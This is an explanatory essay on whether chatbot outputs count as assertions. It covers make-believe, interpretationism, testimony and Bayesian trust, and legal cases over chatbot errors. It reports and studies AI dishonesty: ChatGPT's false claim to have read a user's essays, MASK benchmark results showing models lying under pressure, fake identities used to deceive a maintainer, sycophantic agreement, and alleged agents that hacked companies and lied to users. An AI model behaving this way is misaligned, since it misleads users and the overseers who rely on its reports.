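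Critical Inquiry's *Again Theory* (2023), an online forum about language models, made the essay topical again. According to Katz's *Presence in Language Learning Models* (2023), the essay implies that a chatbot's outputs are not really texts, and that anyone who takes them to mean something is under a delusion, though perhaps a pleasant one.

Katz resists this by considering student essays. A student may mainly intend to complete an assignment and get a good grade, and may imitate academic phrases to do so. A teacher can often explain what the student was doing in the essay better than the student can, but the student would not recognise this explanation as their own intention. Katz asks what kind of intention this is if the student cannot recognise it. This is a good reason not to equate meaning with an intention the author could report. However, the student, unlike the waves, still intends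 to write something for someone to read, and a very minimal intentionalist would accept that as enough.

Bewes argues that intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. For example, Toni Morrison's *Playing in the Dark* finds the history of African Americans in works by Edgar Allan Poe and Willa Cather, regardless of what those authors intended. But this shows only that a work can mean more than its author had in mind, not that there can be meaning without an author.

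In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, Underwood (2023) argues that language models count against Bender's position. They imitate large collections of writing rather than individual minds, and their success supports thinkers such as Michel Foucault, who treated meaning as a collective phenomenon. But Underwood adds that developers had to train GPT-3 to distinguish its own words from the user's to turn it into ChatGPT, so even a language model has to make inferences about speakers. The models' success is also consistent with an intentionalist view of meaning, because the people who wrote the training text had intentions.

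The comparison with waves is weak because chatbots, unlike the sea, were made to write English. If a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary English meaning, readers do not have to supply the meaning of "The museum closes at six today", but they may be imagining someone who says it.

The dispute over intention may now have practical stakes, though Knapp and Michaels thought it had none. Drawing on literary theories that emphasise the reader's response, the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argued that the US Constitution's free speech protections should cover computer output that nobody intended. In *Against Theory, now with bots!*, Siraganian replies that anyone who separates speech from intention misunderstands both speech and language.

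### Make-believe

The philosopher Kendall Walton drew a different lesson from a case much like the poem on the beach. Suppose cracks in a rock happen to spell a story that begins "Once upon a time there were three bears". Walton thinks people who know nobody wrote it can still find it suspenseful or funny, and can use it much as they would any other story.

For Walton, a proposition is fictional if a game of make-believe requires the players to imagine it. When children decide that the floor is lava, it becomes fictional that anyone who steps on the carpet gets burned. A prop is an object that helps determine what the players should imagine. If a doll falls into a puddle, it is fictional that a baby has fallen into a puddle, even if nobody planned this. The maker's intentions do not matter, so an actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana, even though nobody grew it to be used as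 a dagger.

Mallory applies this to chatbots and calls their outputs "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". The string on the visitor's screen is a prop, and the chatbot is a character in the game. When "The museum closes at six today" appears, the character has, within the fiction, told the visitor the closing time.

People can learn facts from such games. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the hearer to imagine that Italy is a boot, and the hearer learns where Crotone really is. Walton calls this prop-oriented make-believe, because the players care about the prop and not just the story. For the museum sentence, the process would have three steps:

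1. The visitor imagines that somebody has answered the question, and reads the string as English.
2. Within the game, the visitor learns that the museum closes at six.
3. The visitor takes this content out of the game and believes it, relying on how the system produces its answers.

A Ouija board allows the same first two steps but gives no good reason to take the last. The visitor may then tell a friend, "The chatbot says it closes at six." On Mallory's view this is literally false, because the chatbot has said nothing, but the friend can ignore the pretence and still accept the closing time.

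Mallory argues for this account mainly by elimination. If chatbot text is meaningless and people treat it as meaningful, then they are either deluded on a huge scale or pretending, and pretence is more plausible. But a traveller who reads a departure board does not believe that the board is talking, and does not seem to be pretending that it is. The traveller reads sentences that have a meaning in English and relies on the system behind them. If a chatbot's sentences also have their ordinary meaning, people can read them in the same way. Mallory can rule out this third possibility only by assuming that the outputs are meaningless, which is the disputed claim that Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend.

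Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts chatbots on a level with calculators. Mallory accepts much of this comparison, holding that people also engage in make-believe when they "ask" a calculator for the sum of two numbers and treat the marks on its display as an answer. On Mallory's view, chatbots are more convincing characters, as characters in current computer games are more convincing than Pac-Man, but they are no less fictional. Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots are closer than calculators to human speakers in substance as well as appearance. They also see a tension in Mallory's suggestion that users can learn about the model's internal workings through this make-believe, as people learn about a subject through a scientific model. If all scientific models are fictions in the same sense, it is unclear what separates a literal asserter from a fictional one.

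The objection works against the claim that chatbots differ from calculators only as props. It is weaker against the claim that users are pretending, because a prop can have some of the features that the game assigns to it. Baker Street, for example, is a prop in the Sherlock Holmes stories and also a real street. Users could likewise pretend that a chatbot is a full speaker when it is really a proto-asserter.

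Make-believe explains conversations with companion chatbots better than it explains asking a chatbot for opening hours. Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, uses it to explain why people can be fond of a chatbot but have few qualms about wiping its memory. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, Roberts thinks that users enjoy imagining a friend but know that little is at stake morally. His argument is philosophical and does not rest on a survey of users, and some users do have qualms. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it within days. These protests do not refute Roberts, because people can protest the loss of a character they know is fictional, as readers did when Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes.

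*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (Friend and Goffin, 2025) accepts that the comparison with fiction offers insight, but argues that it does not resolve ethical worries about chatbots that imitate empathy. Critics fear that these chatbots make users dependent, exploit them or reduce their autonomy. Some philosophers have found fictionalism reassuring because people who know they are pretending are not deluded, but only some of the possible harms require a false belief. A person can become dependent on a game while knowing it is a game, and Roberts warns that a likeable character can persuade users of real falsehoods.

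The reminder example shows how pretence and belief can mix. A user who reads "I will remind you tomorrow" may only be pretending that somebody has made a promise. But if the user then decides not to set an alarm, they really believe that a reminder will come. A theatre audience, by contrast, does not call the police about a stage murder, because it knows the murder is pretence.

### Interpretation as what having a mind consists in

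Interpretationists hold that what a speaker means and believes is whatever a charitable interpreter could work out, so there need not be a mind hidden behind the behaviour for readers to detect or imagine. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a stranger's language from scratch. Suppose the stranger makes the same sounds whenever it rains. The sounds may mean that it is raining, but only if the stranger has noticed the rain and is being sincere. The interpreter therefore has to work out the stranger's meanings, beliefs and desires together. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer an interpretation on which the stranger is mostly right and mostly reasonable.

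Daniel Dennett held a related view about minds in general. Someone playing against a chess program cannot work through its code, but can predict that it will move a threatened queen by assuming that it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He thought that if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

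According to interpretationism, what a chatbot means depends on the interpretation that best fits all the evidence, so a user can misinterpret a chatbot just as a traveller can misinterpret a stranger. Interpretationists disagree about what evidence to include. David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas the interpreter that David Lewis described in 1974 has all the physical facts. The difference matters for a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one, an example that Ned Block used against behavioural tests. The machine's behaviour would look intelligent, but an interpreter who could see inside it would have reason to think it was not intelligent.

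On Lewis's version of interpretationism, research on the internal activity of language models is direct evidence about their minds. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein similarly consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman explicitly apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* If the best interpretation of the museum's chatbot is that it believes the museum closes at six and wants the visitor to know, it meets much of what Grice required, though it would still need to want the visitor to recognise this aim.

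But several interpretations may fit equally well. When the chatbot prints "six", it may want to inform the visitor, to please the visitor, or, as Frankish suggests, only to make a good move in a chat game. An interpreter can try to distinguish these possibilities with a leading question. If the visitor says "You close at five, don't you?" and the chatbot agrees, it seems to want to please. But someone who favours the first interpretation can say that the chatbot still wants to inform people and too readily believes what they tell it. Interpreters can nearly always fit a different desire to the same behaviour by changing the beliefs they attribute.

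Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. This reply works if the rivals describe the same facts in different ways. It is less convincing here, because wanting to inform someone and wanting to please them are different aims, and Grice's analysis depends on the difference. Evidence from inside the model may help to decide between them. For example, if the chatbot internally represents the correct time but prints what the visitor hopes to read, its answer can't be explained by its being too trusting. If all the evidence still leaves a tie, an interpretationist should probably accept that there is no fact about which aim the chatbot has. The same could be true of a shop assistant who both flatters and informs customers.

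Mallory lists Davidson among the philosophers who held that a machine's words refer to things in the world only if the machine has the right connections to those things, however well it converses. An interpretationist like Davidson can therefore consistently deny that a fluent chatbot means anything.

### What users ascribe to chatbots

In a version of the Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, nearly 300 participants exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a human-like persona. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21%. Participants who chose a program falsely believed that it was a person. But visitors to a museum's website usually know that they are using a chatbot, so these figures are little evidence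 of what those visitors believe.

In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it had conscious experiences, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more consciousness to it. Consciousness is different from an intention to inform or deceive. Markus Kneer found in 2021 that people who read about a robot's false statement were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive, and called the statement a lie as readily as when a person made it.

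Answers like these do not show whether people believe what they say or are pretending. Most people who know the stories would say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, without believing that he exists. Mallory's test is whether an attitude affects a person's other beliefs and actions as beliefs normally do. A 2025 experiment by Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming comes closer to applying this test. Their 410 participants rated a language model's mental capacities, then made decisions they could revise after seeing its advice. Participants who rated the model as more intelligent were more likely to follow its advice, while those who attributed more experience to it were, if anything, less likely to. The ratings of intelligence therefore look like real beliefs, but it remains unclear whether people believed that the model had experiences.

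Even a perfect survey could test only part of the claim about illusion, because it could show that users believe a chatbot intends to tell them things, but not that this belief is false. That depends on the chatbot. The claim about pretence is mainly about users, so experiments can test it more directly. For instance, researchers could ask users whether the chatbot wanted them to know the closing time, then invite those who said yes to bet money that it would behave as if it did. Users who refused the bet were probably pretending.

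Interpretationism concerns the best interpretation, not the most popular one, so the number of people who attribute intentions to chatbots is no evidence for it. How well those attributions predict a chatbot's replies would be more relevant. Researchers could ask one group of users to predict the replies by thinking about what the chatbot believes and wants, and another group by thinking about which text usually comes next. If the first group did much better on unfamiliar questions, Dennett would have a reason to say that they had found something real.

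## Whether to believe what a model says

A visitor who reads "The museum closes at six today" from a chatbot has to decide whether to rely on it. People can learn from a source by treating it as an instrument, like a thermometer, and believing it because its readings usually match the facts. They can also learn by taking a speaker's word. Taking someone's word seems to require a speaker who can assert things, so if chatbots cannot assert anything, visitors may have to treat them as instruments.

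### Evidence and assurance

A review of the philosopher Richard Moran's *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example in which Sang-Hee tells a friend that a store closes early tonight, and the friend changes plans. The friend might reason that Sang-Hee is usually right about such things, which would treat her remark as evidence, much like a notice on the store's door. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Moran argues that being told something gives the hearer a different kind of reason. Sang-Hee has freely taken responsibility for the truth of what she says, and the friend believes her, not just her statement.

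Moran uses this idea to fill a gap in Grice's analysis, which makes the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention part of its reason for belief. It is not obvious why recognising the intention should be a reason to believe. Customers who can see that a car dealer wants them to believe a car is sound may become suspicious instead. Moran answers that the hearer has a reason because they recognise the speaker as giving an assurance.

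Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* draws a related distinction between telling a hearer something and only affecting the evidence available to them. A speaker who tells the hearer something invites their trust and takes on some of the responsibility for the resulting belief, which otherwise rests with the hearer. Trust in this sense is more than reliance. People rely on clocks, but a stopped clock doesn't let them down in the way a friend does by answering a question carelessly.

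An assurance can still be worth little, as when an attendant on their first morning sincerely vouches for a closing time they have misremembered. Moran accepts that an assurance gives the hearer a *good* reason only if further conditions are met. On a rival view, the hearer's reason comes from the reputation the speaker stakes on the claim.

The positions on chatbot speech differ over whose word the visitor can take. On the proxy view, the visitor can take the museum's word, at least when the museum's own chatbot gives the opening hours. If the output is only a quasi-assertion or a move in a game of make-believe, nobody has given an assurance, and the visitor has to rely on the system as an instrument. Mallory accepts this and adds that chatbots built in different ways deserve different levels of confidence. If Cappelen and Dever are right that ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions, it may be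 able to tell people things, but to give an assurance it must also take responsibility for what it says. A proto-asserter might take only partial responsibility.

### Freiman's case for a new category

Conversational systems fit neither category well, because they can answer follow-up questions in English, unlike a thermometer, but may be unable to take responsibility for anything. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman rejects both categories and proposes a third, "technology-based beliefs", which takes account of the content of the sentences without treating their source as a human agent.

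In his later paper on AI-testimony, Freiman argues that the usual theories of testimony exclude machines because they assume that machines lack intentions, that people cannot judge them by norms, and that they cannot be objects of trust. He thinks these theories were based on human speakers, and that revising the concept of testimony is better than forcing machines into it or leaving their outputs out. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on this debate, calls such proposals the "Revisionary Stance". It contrasts them with merely modelling AI systems as testifiers, which need not change what "testimony" means.

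*Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) also finds problems with both categories, but proposes a classification that does not focus on the AI's properties. This approach has some appeal because two visitors can treat the same chatbot differently. One may accept "six" as they would an attendant's answer, while the other treats it as a hint and checks the museum's website.

Freiman is right that people learn from chatbots in a way that older theories did not anticipate. But the new category covers invented closing times as well as correct ones, so it does not help the visitor decide whether to believe the one the chatbot gave.

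### How much a report should change a belief

Suppose the visitor thinks beforehand that five and six are equally likely closing times. One chatbot gives "six" 90% of the time when the museum closes at six, and 14% of the time when it closes at five. If it gives "six", Bayes' theorem puts the probability that the museum closes at six at

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.45 / 0.52 ≈ 0.87

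A second chatbot tends to echo the user's guess. When the visitor asks, "You close at six, don't you?", it agrees 90% of the time if this is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Its "six" raises the probability only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The two chatbots are equally likely to answer "six" when it is correct, but they differ in how often they answer "six" when it is wrong. A visitor who checked only the cases where six is correct would therefore think them equally good. The echoing chatbot is more useful when it disagrees. If it answers "five" to the same leading question, the probability of five rises from 50% to 80%.

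How far the visitor should believe the answer also depends on what they had reason to believe before asking. If they had good reason to think there was only a 10% chance that the museum closes at six, the first chatbot's "six" would raise this to about 42%, so five would still be more likely. Getting a second "six" from the same chatbot raises the original 87% to about 98% if its errors are independent random draws, but adds nothing if both answers come from the same outdated web page.

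These calculations would be the same for an attendant, an electronic sign or a chatbot with the same percentages, whether or not any of them had asserted anything. An attendant who agrees with whatever visitors suggest may be giving a real assurance, but is a poor guide to the closing time. Whether it is reasonable to rely on a source therefore depends on how closely its outputs vary with the truth, although an assurance also means that someone has to answer for the claim.

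### Measured error rates

In practice, visitors do not know these percentages, though researchers have tried to measure them for election questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six leading models in June 2026, with web search switched on, using questions about voting in ten US states. Of 900 answers in English to ordinary voters' questions, 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong. About 12% were outdated or wrong, including two that gave the wrong date for Election Day. Most of the other flawed answers were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline.

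OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. Across all six models, the rate fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, although the facts were the same. The models did much better than the echoing chatbot when the researchers asked leading questions built on false or misleading claims. No model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time, though some gave noncommittal answers much more often. But these claims concerned past controversies that news media had covered, so the result may not hold for details such as a museum's closing time.

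These figures can't be generalized to all questions about voting, because De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once in each language and chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a different test, by Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. The two tests used different questions and standards, so their results do not conflict.

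A chatbot is hard to treat as an instrument with a known error rate. A thermometer's maker can state how accurate it is between two temperatures, but a chatbot's accuracy depends on the topic, the language and the wording of the question, and a user may not know which tests resemble their own question. Citations are not a reliable guide either, since de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between how a model cites sources and how accurate it is.

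### Lying, misleading and bullshit

On a common definition, people lie if they state something they believe to be false, intending the hearer to accept it as true. They can also mislead by saying something true. For example, if a museum's last entry is at five and a visitor asks whether they can come at half past five, the answer "The museum closes at six today" is misleading. Many of the incomplete answers about voting could mislead in the same way, though nothing suggests the models intended to mislead.

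Some cases look more like lies. When Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it falsely replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." According to Stone and Stojnić, it later promised "a full, honest response" and then gave another false account of what it had read. But these false statements were lies only if ChatGPT believed that it had not read the essays and intended Guinzburg to think that it had.

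Some philosophers argue that such falsehoods are neither lies nor "hallucinations", the usual name for facts that a model invents. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and someone who hallucinates misperceives the world. They prefer to call chatbot output "bullshit", in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word. A student who has not done the reading but tries to sound knowledgeable is bullshitting, because the student does not care whether the claims are true. The argument for applying this to ChatGPT runs as follows:

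1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it does not.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey the truth.
3. If it has some, its aim is to produce convincing, human-like text, because that is what its makers designed it to do.
4. So in either case it is indifferent to whether its outputs are true.

They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They think ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, since its function is to seem like a speaker with beliefs and aims of its own, but they accept that this claim is more controversial. They also deny that accuracy refutes the charge, since good bullshit often contains some truth.

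The second step would also apply to the electronic sign at the museum, which has no intentions either, yet it would be strange to call its correct closing time bullshit. Defenders of the argument anticipate a similar objection about rocks and reply that rocks do not produce text that looks like speech. That reply does not exclude the sign, which does produce such text. The sign's closing time seems not to be bullshit because the sign's function is to show the museum's hours. The argument therefore depends on the third step's claim about what ChatGPT is for. That claim describes training on prediction fairly well, but it leaves out post-training that rewards correct answers. It is more convincing where post-training has rewarded agreement with the user.

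Other critics would define bullshit by features of the output instead of the process behind it. They argue that indifference to truth is not enough to make something bullshit. People who ask a question are indifferent to whether it is true, because questions are neither true nor false, but their questions are not bullshit. On their account, an unsupported closing time, stated confidently, could be bullshit whether it came from a chatbot or an attendant, while an accurate quotation from today's timetable would not be. This distinction would be more useful to the visitor than a label that applies to everything a chatbot prints.

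### Separating dishonesty from error

If a model were wholly indifferent to the truth, it would make no sense to ask whether it contradicts what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure this separately from accuracy. They wrote about 1,500 tests, each built around a factual claim such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A test has three stages:

1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", which creates an incentive to state something false, for instance in a press statement.
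2. In separate prompts, they ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another language model works out which version of the claim each reply supports, and a program compares them.

The benchmark counts a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and an inaccuracy when the belief contradicts the facts. If a museum closes at six, a model that "believes" it closes at five and gives "five" under pressure is inaccurate but honest. A model that gives "six" whenever it is asked neutrally but "five" under pressure is lying, even if "five" is correct.

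Of the 30 models tested, none in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, and much of the rest consisted of evasive replies. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The relationship between honesty and scale is of more lasting interest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the lower honesty, because a model that answers inconsistently has no belief to contradict, and larger models answer more consistently.

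Ren and colleagues also checked their labels by asking GPT-4o whether the replies it had given under pressure were true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases labeled honest or lying. This suggests that the conflict is not just a product of the scoring, though a model could also recognize someone else's false statement as false.

The benchmark treats belief as a pattern of consistent answers given without pressure. This definition does not require consciousness or any particular internal state, so the test can be applied to any chatbot, but it assumes that unpressured answers are sincere. If a model gave the same false answer every time, whether to please users or to deceive them, the benchmark would class it as honest but mistaken. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the answers with patterns inside the model that track truth, like those Marks and Tegmark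 found.

The test is weaker on intent, because Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into their scenarios and did not check whether the model had it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure prompt. One asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and another asks it to generate disinformation. A model that complies may harm people who read the result, but it has not necessarily tried to deceive the user, who asked for a falsehood. On the proxy view, the user may be the one lying. Other prompts test whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already produced, which is much closer to an ordinary lie.

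### Whether "dishonest" is only a metaphor

If models cannot assert, then strictly speaking they cannot lie, because lying requires making a statement. Calling them "dishonest" could still be more than a figure of speech. *Photuris* fireflies deceive their prey with false signals, although they assert nothing. A chatbot could be dishonest in a similar functional sense if it represents one thing as true, produces text that conveys another, and does so because of the effect on its readers.

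MASK provides evidence of the first two features, if representation is understood thinly, but an actor reciting a false line has them too. To test for the third, researchers could tell a model in some trials that the reader has the museum's timetable open, and in others that the reader cannot check. A model that gives the false time only when the reader cannot check is responding to its chance of being believed. The fake identities in the AISI incident are stronger evidence of this feature than most of the benchmark, since they could help only by deceiving the maintainer. Even this functional sense of dishonesty leaves out the blame that people usually attach to it, because blame requires someone who can answer for what they did.

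How far to rely on a chatbot also depends on whether its false statements are dishonest or mistaken. Suppose the museum tests its chatbot with neutral questions and finds that it answers "six" 90% of the time when this is true and 14% when it is false. The museum then adds an instruction to sell as many late tickets as possible. If the chatbot's mistakes come only from outdated pages, these figures should stay much the same. If it contradicts its own information when a falsehood would help sell tickets, the 14% could rise to 60%. A visitor who began at even odds and relied on the museum's test would then be 87% confident in the answer "six", when 60% would be justified.

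## Who is responsible for what a model says

Suppose a museum's chatbot prints "The museum closes at six today", and a visitor takes a taxi there at half past five and finds the doors locked. People can decide who should pay for the taxi without settling whether the chatbot asserted anything. If a tile fell off the museum's roof and hit the visitor, they would ask who should have mended the roof, and they can ask a similar question about the chatbot.

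The museum has the closest connection to the mistake. It endorsed the chatbot's answers by offering them on its website, it controls the timetable and the chatbot's instructions, and it hopes to profit from ticket sales. The developer has more control over how often the model makes things up, and could foresee that it sometimes would, but has no view on when this museum closes. Users control what they do with an answer. A visitor who believes "six" has done nothing wrong, but one who reads a warning that the answer may be out of date and still prints it on a poster is responsible for the poster. The model has no money to pay compensation and, if Butlin and Viebahn are right, has nothing to lose. Sometimes nobody is responsible, for instance if a burst pipe closes the building early.

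Some of these grounds are weaker than others. Profit is a weak ground on its own, since the museum's electricity supplier profits too. Foreseeability is not enough without control, because a journalist who writes about chatbots' mistakes can foresee them but cannot prevent them. Nickel thought that law or convention could settle who is responsible for a machine's words, and courts have begun to settle it.

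### Air Canada's refund policy

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

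The tribunal treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading representation, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

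The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a representation, and it did not look for anyone who had meant it. It judged fault by whether the airline had taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, a test that does not depend on what anyone believed about refunds. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence, but the reasoning would apply easily to the museum.

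### An accusation that nobody believed

A developer is less closely connected to a general-purpose chatbot's output. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After further queries, it produced a summary containing the false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claim was untrue, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

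In a court filing, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a tool that assists users and argued that Riehl's use of it did not cause a "publication". In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to someone other than the person it is about. Walters replied that telling Riehl was enough, in a passage on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He compared OpenAI's warnings to those of a gossip who begins, "Now this may not be true, but…"

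The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It gave three independent reasons, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, and the absence of a publication was not one of them. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025):

- **The reader.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things.
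- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a system that OpenAI knew would make mistakes, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable however careful it was.
- **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

The first reason concerns how a reader would understand the output, so it leaves open what ChatGPT or OpenAI meant. It also depends on Riehl's experience, and a reader without that experience might reasonably believe a similar accusation. Goldman points out that there is little reason to bring these claims if disclaimers are enough to defeat them. A warning that covers every answer also does not help readers work out which ones to doubt.

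As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The court considered OpenAI's state of mind and took its efforts to reduce errors as evidence against malice. Even if researchers found that the model internally represented the accusation as false, this would not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

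### Character A.I. and protected speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, arose from the death of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her complaint alleged that he became addicted to the app and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed her allegations were true.

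The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia replied that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate a message. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported her. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that output can reflect the expressive choices of a chatbot's creators and users, and warned that without First Amendment protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

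The court allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech. The court reasoned that speech must be expressive, and drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in an earlier case about whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful and remove them. In a footnote, the court cited a 1983 case about a talking cat and added that the chatbot is not a "person" with rights of its own.

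Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output is related to the philosophical question about communicative intentions, but distinct from it. The First Amendment also protects instrumental music, which asserts nothing, so a ruling that chatbot output is protected would not show that chatbots assert things. The law professor Mary Anne Franks points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that such a ruling would not end a company's liability either, since speech can also be incitement or a threat.

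The court let most of Garcia's claims proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. It also held that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The court cited an allegation that Google employees had worried about people reading too much into a model's text, in a passage that quotes Bender and her colleagues. Their argument that readers imagine a speaker thus became evidence that companies could foresee the danger. Garcia separately sought the return of the defendants' profit from Sewell's subscription and personal data.

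*Garcia v. Character Technologies* ended without a final ruling on the speech question. A later order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) records that the parties settled in January 2026 and that the court closed the case.

### What companies owe the users of fictional characters

Garcia said in her complaint that her son did not understand that the character was not real. Many users do understand this, and on the make-believe view they are playing a game. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) accept the make-believe view but deny that the players are therefore responsible for what happens to them. On their account, people are morally responsible for harm that arises from what they create if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it.

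They compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men, but Goethe could not monitor his readers or change the copies they owned. Game developers can study how people play and release updates. A chatbot company controls less of the story than a novelist does because each user helps create it, but the company can monitor individual conversations and change the product at any time. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, changed its product when it noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users.

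Voinea and colleagues also argue that companies design chatbots to be "leaky" fiction, which makes it hard to keep the game separate from real life. Chatbots remember past conversations, appear in windows that look like ordinary messaging apps, and produce lines such as "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". The companies therefore have a duty to remind users that the character is fictional, protect minors, test for harmful replies and monitor the chatbot after release. If grave harms persist despite this, they may have to withdraw it.

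Much of this argument would work without the premise about fiction, since foreseeability and control also make manufacturers responsible for dangerous toasters. The premise mainly adds the duty to keep the fiction visible, which suits companion chatbots better than the museum's. Character A.I. warns users that everything its characters say is made up. The museum could hardly give the same warning about its opening hours, because it wants visitors to rely on them. Another drawback is that monitoring may require a company to read conversations that users regard as private.

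### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits are separate but coordinated and contain large identical passages. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the core allegation is that OpenAI violated laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing.

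States suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked into other companies and lied to users, and say that all these risks were foreseeable. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so.

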